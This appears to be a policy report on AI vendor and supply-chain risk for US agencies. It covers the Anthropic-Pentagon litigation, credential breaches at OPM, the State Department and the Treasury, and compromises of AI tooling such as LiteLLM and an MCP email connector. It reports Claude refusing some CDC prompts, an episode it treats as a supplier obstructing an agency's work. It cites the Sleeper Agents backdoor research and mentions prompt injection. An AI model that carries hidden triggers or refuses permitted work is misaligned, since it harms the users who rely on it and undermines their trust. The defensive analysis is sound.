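The government's case began with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during military operations. He also warned of hidden "backdoors" and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. As evidence that Anthropic might do harm, he cited its contract terms, its statements to the press and an episode in which one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation.

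Anthropic answered with a declaration from its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and Judge Lin found that the government had not rebutted it. A deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot reach, change or shut down the model. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

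The government's position then shifted. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in model updates. By the time of the summary judgment motions, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version, and wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

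This is a much stronger argument, and Anthropic's account is consistent with it. In its appeal brief, the company accepted that it could influence how its models behave, though "only prior to operational deployment". The supplier therefore has an opportunity to influence a model's behavior each time it provides a replacement.

Testing should reduce the risk but cannot remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger trained models to misbehave when a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. A customer who does not know the cue could run many tests without seeing anything wrong. The government could have made this argument, but Judge Lin noted that the official record did not explain why the Pentagon's own testing would be inadequate. The same difficulty applies to every developer's models, and the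 government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The remaining issue was Anthropic's intentions, and the evidence on them was weak. Michael did not identify any step the company had taken to stop the operation that its executive had asked about. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Anthropic also argued in its brief that a real saboteur would have accepted the contract quietly.

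Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations is better supported, although the role was contractual. He based it on a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this, but a customer that honours its contracts would have had to make the call, and a military planner would understandably dislike that.

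### Two courts, two readings

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She thought the security rationale was a pretext, partly because officials kept acting as if they trusted the company. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports in the court file, the NSA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

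Critics of the ruling thought it underrated the military's need for certainty. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that judges should review national security claims, but argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the Pentagon should not have to accept.

On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation and told the parties to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas played down the difference between affecting a model before delivery and affecting it afterward. He reasoned that the Pentagon would need a new model within three months, and that it would be "totally different from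 the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao ruled against Anthropic because they read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product in a way that denies its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The test, they wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They answered the argument that there is no kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". They also held that Hegseth could make a clean break without examining every contractor's every use of Claude. On free speech, they found that he had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

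Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and maliciously adding functions. She warned that, on the majority's reading, the supplier that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Read literally, the majority's test could cover the whole industry, because any company that trains successive versions of a model shapes its behaviour, and every commercial model refuses some requests. Its refusal to sign set Anthropic apart. The two courts were closer on the facts than their results suggest, since neither relied on a finding that Anthropic could reach into a running copy of Claude. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

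Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Secretary skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses the ruling here, the section 4713 designation remains in force.

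### What a vendor can do under each hosting arrangement

The Pentagon's original fear would be reasonable in a vendor's ordinary cloud, where the vendor can replace the model at any time. Commercial Claude also has safeguards that can intervene in real time, and in 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The government's lawyers cited the episode repeatedly. Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it. Still, the episode is the clearest example in the case of a supplier's design choices obstructing an agency's work, which can happen without anyone intending it.

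Claude Gov is different because Anthropic hands over the model and other companies run it, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it has no kill switch. Those companies can presumably shut down the servers or replace the model files, so the agency still depends on outside suppliers, though not on Anthropic. The Pentagon's designation did not cover the companies that run the servers.

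The only abrupt cut-off in the dispute came from the government. On 27 February the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for federal agencies, suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove it. Anthropic argued that nobody would keep a saboteur in military systems for six months. The deadline also suggests that the military would struggle to replace a model quickly if its supplier did fail.

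Los Alamos has the most control over its copy. OpenAI has no network connection through which to change or disable o3, and the laboratory can physically keep running the model indefinitely, whatever the contract allows. The appeals court's remark about amber still applies, because the laboratory needs new weights from OpenAI to keep up, and each delivery again raises the question of what OpenAI has put in them. Fully testing each new version, as the NSA and its partners advise, and keeping the old version ready would limit the damage from a bad update.

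OpenAI may also have a say in how the laboratories use its models. In January 2025 it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in their nuclear security work, with advice from its researchers who hold security clearances. It did not say whether the review could block a use. If it could, the laboratories accepted something close to what the Pentagon later called an operational veto.

An agency can avoid depending on a vendor's cooperation by running a model whose weights the developer has published, since nobody can withdraw them. The files could still be altered, as ordinary software was in attacks such as SolarWinds. The agency also inherits whatever the developer trained into the model, and it may have no contract that lets it demand a repair.

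## Stolen credentials: the personnel office, the State Department and the Treasury

Los Alamos and the Pentagon had to protect the model itself, but agencies also have to protect the credentials that give access to their records. The public evidence on stolen credentials is better, because US agencies must notify Congress of major incidents, and some incidents lead to full inquiries.

Between 2014 and 2024, intruders whom US officials linked to China used stolen credentials to breach the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the State Department and the Treasury. None of the breaches involved AI. At OPM the intruders used one person's login. At the State Department and the Treasury they used secrets that belonged to a supplier's software. An AI agent's keys are more like those secrets than like a person's login.

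### OPM: a contractor's login

OPM is the US government's human resources agency, and in 2014 it also ran most background investigations for people seeking sensitive federal jobs. Applicants listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health treatment, and OPM kept the files.

In March 2014 the government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, warned OPM that someone was copying data out of its network. OPM decided to watch the intruder before acting. During that time, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), the intruder took documents describing the systems that held the background investigations.

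The committee's investigators called this intruder X1. On 7 May, while OPM was watching X1, someone the investigators called X2 logged in with OPM credentials assigned to an employee of KeyPoint, a background-check contractor. X2 then installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way back in. On 27 May OPM expelled X1 in an operation it named the "Big Bang", without knowing that X2 existed.

After logging in with the KeyPoint credentials, X2 moved through the network, obtained credentials with more privileges, and copied the investigation files in July and August. In December X2 reached an Interior Department data centre and took the OPM personnel records stored there, followed by the fingerprints around 26 March 2015. Federal Times (2015) reported that valid credentials also gave the intruders access to encrypted files. Encryption likewise does not protect model weights from an intruder who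 has valid credentials for them.

X2 stayed for just over 11 months after the May login, and the committee traced related activity back to December 2013. On 15 April 2015, OPM reported suspicious traffic to the web address opmsecurity.org after a contractor on its security team raised an alert. Someone had registered the address to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name.

#### What OPM lost

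The totals are easy to confuse, because OPM announced two thefts and many people appeared in both. ISOO's *Update on Recent Cyber Incidents at OPM* (2015), a notice from the federal office that oversees classified information, gives OPM's figures:

- Background investigations: 21.5 million people, made up of 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses or partners.
- Personnel records: 4.2 million current and former employees.
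- Both: 3.6 million people, which brings the combined total to 22.1 million.

OPM first counted 1.1 million people with stolen fingerprints. In September 2015 it raised the count to 5.6 million, after analysts found archived records they had not examined (OPM, 2015). The 21.5 million total did not change.

Much of this information, such as fingerprints and family histories, cannot be reset like a password. Krebs on Security (2016), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, explained that the files could also help expose CIA officers. The CIA did its own background checks, so a US diplomat missing from OPM's files might be a CIA officer. The Washington Post reported that the agency withdrew a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a result.

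Krebs also relayed an intelligence source's question about whether intruders who could copy files unnoticed for so long could also have altered them, for instance to grant a clearance to one of their own people. Krebs had not heard a good answer. The question would be more urgent in an agency where an AI agent acts on whatever the record contains.

#### The missing control and the replies

Committee staff concluded that the breach was preventable. They singled out two-factor authentication for remote logins, which requires something besides a password, such as a code or a card. Federal rules had long required it, but OPM did not adopt it until early 2015. The *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, reached the same conclusion. Officials blamed the breach on a state, but the attackers exploited the lack of a control that RAND places at SL1,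 its lowest security level, which is meant to stop amateurs.

A second factor would have made the stolen password useless on its own, but it would not necessarily have removed an intruder who already had a backdoor. That may be why the committee judged only that the full set of missing controls could have delayed, limited or possibly prevented the theft.

The committee also blamed OPM's leaders for ignoring repeated advice from their inspector general, who had warned of the danger since 2005. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) recommended moving federal security towards zero trust, which should have made it harder to get from a contractor's login to other servers and then to another department's data centre.

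OPM replied that the report did not reflect the progress it had made, according to GCN (2016), a magazine about government technology. OPM's inspector general was still finding shortcomings in November 2015. The committee also accused OPM of misleading the public. In July 2014 OPM had acknowledged X1's theft and said that X1 had taken no personal information, in the same weeks that X2 began copying the investigation files. The committee's Republican majority staff wrote the report during a Democratic administration, which may explain some of its tone, but the intelligence office agreed with its main technical finding.

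KeyPoint denied responsibility. Its chief executive, Hess (2015), testified in *OPM Data Breach* that he had seen no evidence linking an earlier intrusion at KeyPoint to the theft, and that the employee had been working on OPM's systems, not KeyPoint's. KeyPoint still introduced multi-factor logins, central logging and stronger separation between its customers' data.

The Japan Times (2015) reported that China's foreign ministry dismissed the American accusation as "absurd logic". OPM offered victims at least three years of free identity protection, and Congress later extended this to ten, as the House Oversight Committee noted.

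### The State Department: a key that could forge logins

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read State Department email without anyone's password. It used one of Microsoft's signing keys to forge tokens, which Microsoft's email service accepted as proof that a user had already signed in.

The most complete account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of government officials and private experts that examined major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. It interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully.

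Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after that process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. It also had no alarm to warn staff that a key was getting old. As a result, the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

The other mistake was in the software that checked tokens. Microsoft had combined its lists of consumer and business keys without properly updating the code that was supposed to tell them apart. Exchange Online, the email service that many governments use, therefore accepted a consumer key for business accounts. Together, the two mistakes made it possible to open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

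#### What the intruders took, and for how long

Storm-0558 used this access selectively, entering mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Its targets included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department, where many of the targets were helping to prepare Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing.

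The Board found that the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department gave the FBI a shorter period for its own mailboxes, from 13 to 20 June. Microsoft traced the earliest entry anywhere to 15 May, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the campaign may have begun earlier. Microsoft's first dates were also unreliable. It told the Commerce Department that the group had entered on 21 June, but later logs showed entry on 6 June.

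#### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security analysts had written an alert rule, "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the applications reading mailboxes with the ones that normally did so. The rule went off on 16 June 2023, a day after analysts first noticed something odd. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

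The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The extra logging for the Commerce Department recorded only what happened after Microsoft switched it on, so Commerce could not reconstruct the earlier intrusion. British victims had the same problem. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

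Some victims did not believe the warnings. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email about his password looked fraudulent, and he learned of the breach from the FBI about a month later.

#### What the Board found missing

Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, and the group switched to phishing almost immediately, which suggested that the fix had worked. Microsoft does not know how the group obtained the key, despite investigating 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it published a post saying the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no such dump, but it did not correct the post until March 2024. It told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would misjudge their own risk.

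The Board concluded that the intrusion should never have happened and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It named several controls that would have prevented, limited or exposed the intrusion, each already in use at one or more major cloud companies:

- Frequent automatic replacement of keys. With monthly replacement, a stolen key works for about a month, whereas this one was seven years old.
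- A record of every token issued. A service that checks tokens against the record would reject a forgery, because the company never issued it. Google had rebuilt much of its system this way after Chinese hackers broke into it in 2009.
- A separate key for each customer, so that a thief who has one key cannot open everyone's mail.
- Tokens tied to a particular request or connection, which are useless if someone copies them. This would mainly stop the theft of genuine tokens, which investigators initially suspected here.
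- Isolated storage for keys, with logs of every access. Without such logs, Microsoft could not determine when the theft took place.

Microsoft replaced its other signing keys, corrected the code that checked tokens and improved its monitoring. In November 2023 it announced a wider security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce, a Board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its foundations. The Board's report was less reassuring, citing a separate intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian state hackers reached senior staff's email and later some source code.

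### The Treasury: a supplier's support key

BeyondTrust, a company in Georgia, sells software that lets technicians control and fix a user's computer remotely. The Treasury used the cloud version to support staff at its headquarters.

On 8 December 2024 BeyondTrust told the Treasury that an intruder had obtained a key the company used to secure this service. The Treasury Department (2024) told Congress on 30 December that the intruder had used the key to override the service's security, connect to staff computers and open unclassified documents. The Treasury attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China called the accusation "unwarranted and groundless", according to Fortune (2025).

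A support tool has to be able to control the computers it supports, so whoever held the key could control them too. WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), from the Western Australian government's security centre, summarised the company's findings that the incident involved 17 customers and that the intruders had used the key to reset passwords within the support service.

The intruders accessed more than 400 desktops and laptops, opened more than 3,000 files and obtained employees' usernames and passwords, according to a later Treasury report described in CPA Practice Advisor's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in Treasury Breach* (2025). They did not get into the Treasury's email or classified systems, and seemed most interested in its work on sanctions, intelligence and international affairs. They also got into Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's computer and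 opened fewer than 50 files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in US Treasury Breach* (2025).

It is not clear how long the intruders had access. The Treasury's notice gives no start date. BeyondTrust noticed unusual behaviour on 2 December, then confirmed it and cancelled the key on 5 December, according to CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software*. The intruders may have had access before 2 December. The Treasury learned of the problem on 8 December, three days after BeyondTrust cancelled the key.

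There is no equivalent of the Board's findings for this case, and the Treasury did not identify a missing control in its notice. The published facts suggest that the key's scope was too broad, since 17 customers were affected and a key that worked for only one customer would have limited the damage to that customer. The Board had recommended limiting keys in this way eight months earlier. BeyondTrust may also have had other weaknesses. During its investigation, it found and repaired two flaws in its remote-access products. It did not describe either as under attack, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA added one to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting.

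BeyondTrust suspended the affected customers' services and updated its cloud products. The Treasury took the service offline and told Congress that it had found no evidence of continuing access. It credited earlier spending on security for the detailed logs that investigators used. In January 2025 it imposed sanctions on a hacker it associated with the breach (*Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025). In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published, lawmakers had asked the department whether it already knew of weaknesses in software from BeyondTrust or other suppliers.

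### The FBI breaches of 2026

The FBI has had at least three reported breaches in 2026, but it is not clear that stolen credentials played a part in any of them. One affected its systems for managing wiretaps and surveillance. *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (Bleiberg, 2026) reported in April that the bureau had classed it as a "major incident", the same legal category as the Treasury breach. The government did not disclose who was responsible or how much data they took.

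In September the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen FBI employee data that exposed analysts working on China, Russia and electronic surveillance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance*). As at OPM, the data could help a foreign intelligence service identify who does intelligence work.

The third breach involved the National Crime Information Center, the database that police across the country use to check warrants and criminal histories. President Trump acknowledged it in November, according to *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Two days earlier, *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (Stevenson, 2026) had reported that it was unclear how the intruders got in or whether they had changed any records. A former FBI official warned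 that attackers could threaten the accuracy of what officers see during a stop. An altered warrant could lead to a wrongful arrest or let a fugitive go.

### Why an agent's keys resemble the later cases

The table compares the credentials in the three older breaches with the key an AI agent might use to reach an agency's records.

| | Contractor's login (OPM) | Microsoft signing key (State) | BeyondTrust key (Treasury) | An AI agent's key |
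|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally uses it | A person | Microsoft's sign-in service | The supplier's support service | The software around the model |
| What it opened | One account, then more as the intruder gained privileges | Essentially any Exchange Online mailbox | The support service of some customers | Whatever the designer allowed, sometimes a whole database |
| Would a second factor at login have stopped the thief? | Probably | No | Probably not | No, unless a person approves each use |
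| Who can cancel it | The agency | Microsoft | BeyondTrust | The agency, or the vendor that hosts the agent |

Two-factor authentication requires a person to supply a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Storm-0558 bypassed this check by forging tokens. A program that fetches records unattended can't supply a second factor, so measures that agencies adopted after the OPM breach, such as cards and codes for staff, do little to protect an agent with a permanent key.

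A machine's key also tends to give more access than a person's. A caseworker needs perhaps a few hundred files, while an agent that serves 500 caseworkers needs all of theirs. If the designer gives the agent one key for everything, a thief who steals it can open all those files. A token that worked for only one request would limit the loss to one file. Such tokens apply the Board's advice on narrow, frequently replaced keys to individual requests.

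People sometimes notice when someone else uses their account, because they see an odd message or a login from another city. An agent's account has no owner to notice this, so the agency has to rely on its logs. The State Department's method could work for agents too, because its rule was based on which applications normally read which mailboxes, and an agent with one narrow job also has a recognisable pattern. If a tool that summarises taxpayers' replies suddenly opens 10,000 bank records, a simple rule can catch it. A general assistant that searches many databases for many people is harder to monitor, because almost anything it does might be legitimate.

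The logs also have to go back far enough. The Board's six-month minimum would not have covered X2's first login at OPM, which was 11 months old by the time anyone noticed. The Board wanted cloud companies to keep logs for the systems that hold signing keys for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. An agency could apply the same rule to its agents' keys.

When a vendor hosts the agent, the agency may not hold the key. Like the Treasury, it would then depend on the supplier to notice a theft, cancel the key and tell the agency. A shared sign-in service adds another dependency. The Board noted that the stolen Microsoft key could also have given access to other applications that trusted the company's sign-in system, although Microsoft was confident that the group had used it only for email. An agent that accepts its users through the same system would be exposed in the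 same way, even if the agency guarded the agent's own key carefully.

An ordinary agent's key cannot be used to forge other people's identities, so losing it is normally much less serious than losing a signing key. The two losses are more alike if the agent can also create accounts, reset passwords or issue tokens, as an IT support agent might. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, which replacing the key every month would not prevent, because the attacker uses the agent's key without stealing it.

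## SolarWinds and later attacks through software suppliers

The intruders who reached the US Treasury in 2024 used a key that belonged to a supplier. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, tampered with a SolarWinds product, and US agencies installed the altered version themselves as a routine update. Attackers now do much the same to open-source software, which many organisations update automatically. In 2026 one of these attacks reached the European Commission, and others hit software that developers use to build AI agents.

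### How a signed update carried a backdoor

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, which monitors and manages the devices on a network and was widely used by US agencies. Orion needs access to whatever it monitors, so administrators commonly gave it sweeping privileges, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*.

The SVR began with a dry run, adding only test code to Orion, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). From February 2020 it hid malicious code in a file that SolarWinds later included in its updates. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the code, which opened a backdoor on the networks where it was installed. GAO first dated the start of the campaign to September 2019, but its *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022)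 moved the date back to as early as January 2019, citing SolarWinds' chief executive. The SVR may therefore have had access to the company's systems for a year before it added malicious code to Orion.

The tampered update carried a valid digital signature because the SVR's code was already in the file when SolarWinds signed it. The SVR had longstanding, covert access to Orion's build process, the steps that turn source code into a finished program, according to CISA's emergency order to agencies, *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*. SolarWinds lacked a check that compared the finished program with the code its engineers had meant to ship. Agencies that updated promptly received the backdoor, while those still running older versions did not.

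The SolarWinds attack was the kind of covert tampering covered by the supply chain laws that the Pentagon later used against Anthropic, although SolarWinds was itself a victim.

The SVR exploited only a few of its backdoors. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a White House deputy national security adviser, said nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had been compromised. Some victims had no connection with the update. CISA found cases in which the intruders had guessed passwords or used poorly secured administrator accounts, so removing Orion could not fully solve the problem.

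FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the compromise. It detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that someone had compromised Orion. On 13 December CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off affected Orion products immediately, the only remedy it knew of at the time, and to report any trace of the malicious file by noon the next day.

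### From Orion to the prosecutors' email

Orion gave the SVR a way into an agency's own network, but many agencies kept their email in Microsoft's cloud. Those agencies often ran their own sign-in server, and the cloud accepted any token with that server's signature. CISA found that the intruders used their administrator privileges to take over the signing key. They could then forge a token for any user and read that user's mail.

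The SVR had to take each victim's own key to forge tokens. Storm-0558 later used a similar method, but one key stolen from Microsoft gave it access to mailboxes at many organisations. According to CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* (2021), nobody checked the SVR's forged tokens against the sign-in server that had supposedly issued them. CISA advised investigators to look afterwards for cloud logins that had no matching entry on the agency's server.

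The intruders also added their own credentials to applications that already had access to an agency's cloud. Changing every employee's password would not remove these credentials. The method matters for AI agents because they normally reach records through such application accounts.

The Department of Justice published the most detailed account of what one agency lost. The intruders compromised email accounts in 27 US attorneys' offices, which prosecute federal crimes. In the four New York offices, they reached the accounts of at least 80% of employees. The department believes they had access from about 7 May to 27 December 2020, and it responded as if they had taken every message and attachment in those accounts. The end date is two weeks after CISA ordered agencies to disconnect Orion, as one would expect if the intruders no longer needed Orion to read the mail.

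Investigators had trouble establishing more than that. CISA warned that Microsoft's cloud services were unlikely to keep activity records older than 90 days. The mailbox log that later helped expose Storm-0558 already cost extra. GAO found that agencies had preserved different amounts of evidence and that information sharing among them was often slow. CISA also warned that even a clean version of Orion carried some risk, because the SVR had probably learned enough about the code to find other flaws in it.

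### The European Commission and its security scanner

Trivy is a free scanner, maintained by Aqua Security, that checks software for known flaws. Developers often run it in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes their programs. Pipelines tend to hold powerful credentials because they install the finished software on live servers.

On 19 March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP used a Trivy project service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). According to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, the European Commission received a compromised copy through its normal update channel. The same day, an intruder obtained a key to a Commission cloud account at Amazon that supports the websites on europa.eu. The intruder searched for more secrets and attached a new access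 key to an existing user to avoid notice, much as the SVR had added credentials to existing applications.

The Commission's security team received alerts on 24 March, five days after the theft, and disabled the keys the next day. On 28 March ShinyHunters, the group that later claimed to have stolen FBI employee data, published the files. The files totaled about 340 gigabytes uncompressed and related to up to 71 clients of the web hosting service, 42 within the Commission and at least 29 at other EU bodies.

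The files included names, usernames and email addresses, and nearly 52,000 of them contained outgoing email. Most of these were automated notices with little content, though some bounced messages may have included text written by members of the public. The intruders did not alter or take down any website, and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. The loss was much smaller than in the OPM breach.

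The intruder could have done more damage because the key carried management rights over other Commission accounts, although CERT-EU found no sign that the intruder had moved into them. The pipeline for a website's hosting account did not need a credential that powerful.

CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy. Its published evidence is circumstantial but consistent: the dates match, the malicious version searched for the same kind of credential, and the Commission was running that version at the time. CERT-EU did not explain how the data passed from TeamPCP's operation to ShinyHunters.

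The Commission was one of many victims. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites an estimate by the incident response firm Mandiant that the campaign had affected more than 1,000 online software environments. Mercor, an AI company, was the first victim to confirm publicly that it had been affected.

### The suppliers an AI agent adds

An agency that deploys an agent takes on suppliers that an ordinary records system does not need.

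- Model files. An agency that runs published weights downloads them from a site such as Hugging Face, sometimes as a copy that a stranger has compressed or adapted. Some older file formats can run code when a program opens them. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code and that the site's scanner had not flagged.
- Model-serving libraries, which load the weights into memory and run the model. A malicious one would work alongside the decrypted weights, so a supply-chain compromise could also become a theft of weights.
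- Connectors, which link an agent to email, databases and other tools, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In September 2025 Koi Security found that an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark was secretly copying the messages it sent to an outside address.
- Plug-ins and agent frameworks, which developers use to extend agents or assemble them. These bring in many further packages that nobody at the agency chose individually.
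- Hosted tools, which run on the supplier's machines, so the agency can neither inspect the software nor hold it at a known version. In August 2025 intruders stole tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce databases. Google's researchers counted more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

### LiteLLM, compromised twice

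The best-documented compromise of an AI component involves LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets programs call hundreds of models from different companies. A gateway commonly holds the keys for all the models it can call, which makes it a good target for credential thieves.

On 24 March 2026, the day the Commission's alerts went off, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an AI gateway, to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The malicious packages collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says its developers believed the attack had started with Trivy, which their own pipeline used to scan for flaws. The attackers appear to have stolen a maintainer's credentials and uploaded the packages directly, bypassing the official release process. The compromise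 of Trivy thus probably led to the attacks on both the Commission's cloud account and LiteLLM.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised packages were available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but warned that anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 might be affected. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to England's health service, lists the packages as available until 13:38, or for about three hours. FutureSearch, an outside user, reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) that it was the first to alert PyPI to the problem.

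The number of installations is harder to establish than the timing, because other products could have installed the package without the organisation asking for it. LiteLLM said these might include agent frameworks and MCP servers. Customers running its official ready-made image, which bundles everything the gateway needs, were safe because the image used fixed component versions.

LiteLLM paused new releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials, brought in Mandiant and rebuilt its pipeline with stronger separation between stages. It also began signing its images. On 21 October attackers compromised the release pipeline itself and published another credential-stealing version, this time both on PyPI and as an image (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026, *Oct 21, 2026 LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised*). Customers on the separate enterprise release were not affected. According to *LiteLLM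 Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), the attackers used stolen tokens for GitHub, which hosts the project's code, both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second approval offers no protection if one intruder holds the credentials for both roles.

Attackers also compromised large suppliers. According to StepSecurity, an attacker used Microsoft's publishing credentials in May 2026 to upload three malicious versions of durabletask, a package for Microsoft's Azure cloud with more than 400,000 downloads a month. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft later shut down more than 70 of its code repositories after hackers planted malware aimed at people who use AI coding agents.

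In November attackers targeted Microsoft's Agent Framework, which developers use to build agents. Two malicious releases stole credentials for Azure and GitHub's automated pipelines, according to Kovacs's *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (2026). The code ran whenever Python started, so a developer could lose credentials without launching an agent. PyPI no longer offers either release, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026).

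### What the published defences would have caught

Four common defences aim to keep a malicious version out. The first is a signature check, which Orion passed. The second is a build record, also called provenance, which is a signed statement of the source code and pipeline that produced a version. The third is pinning, which fixes the exact version a system may install. Fourth, some organisations wait several days before installing a new release, so that others find any problem first. The table gives estimates of how well each defence would have worked.

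| Defence | SolarWinds, 2020 | Trivy, March 2026 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | No | Probably not | Yes, if the developer had signed its packages | Probably not |
| Build record | No | Probably not | Yes, if the installer had required one | Probably not |
| Pinning to an exact file | Only until the next update | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the next update |
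| Waiting a week | No | For the new release, but not for altered labels | Yes | Yes |

Signatures and build records protect against an attacker who bypasses the official pipeline. The durabletask versions had no matching release or build in Microsoft's repository, so a check for one would have rejected them. Neither defence helps much once the attacker controls the pipeline, because the pipeline then signs and records the malicious file as it would a legitimate one. If LiteLLM's pipeline signed the October image in the usual way, the signature would have been valid.

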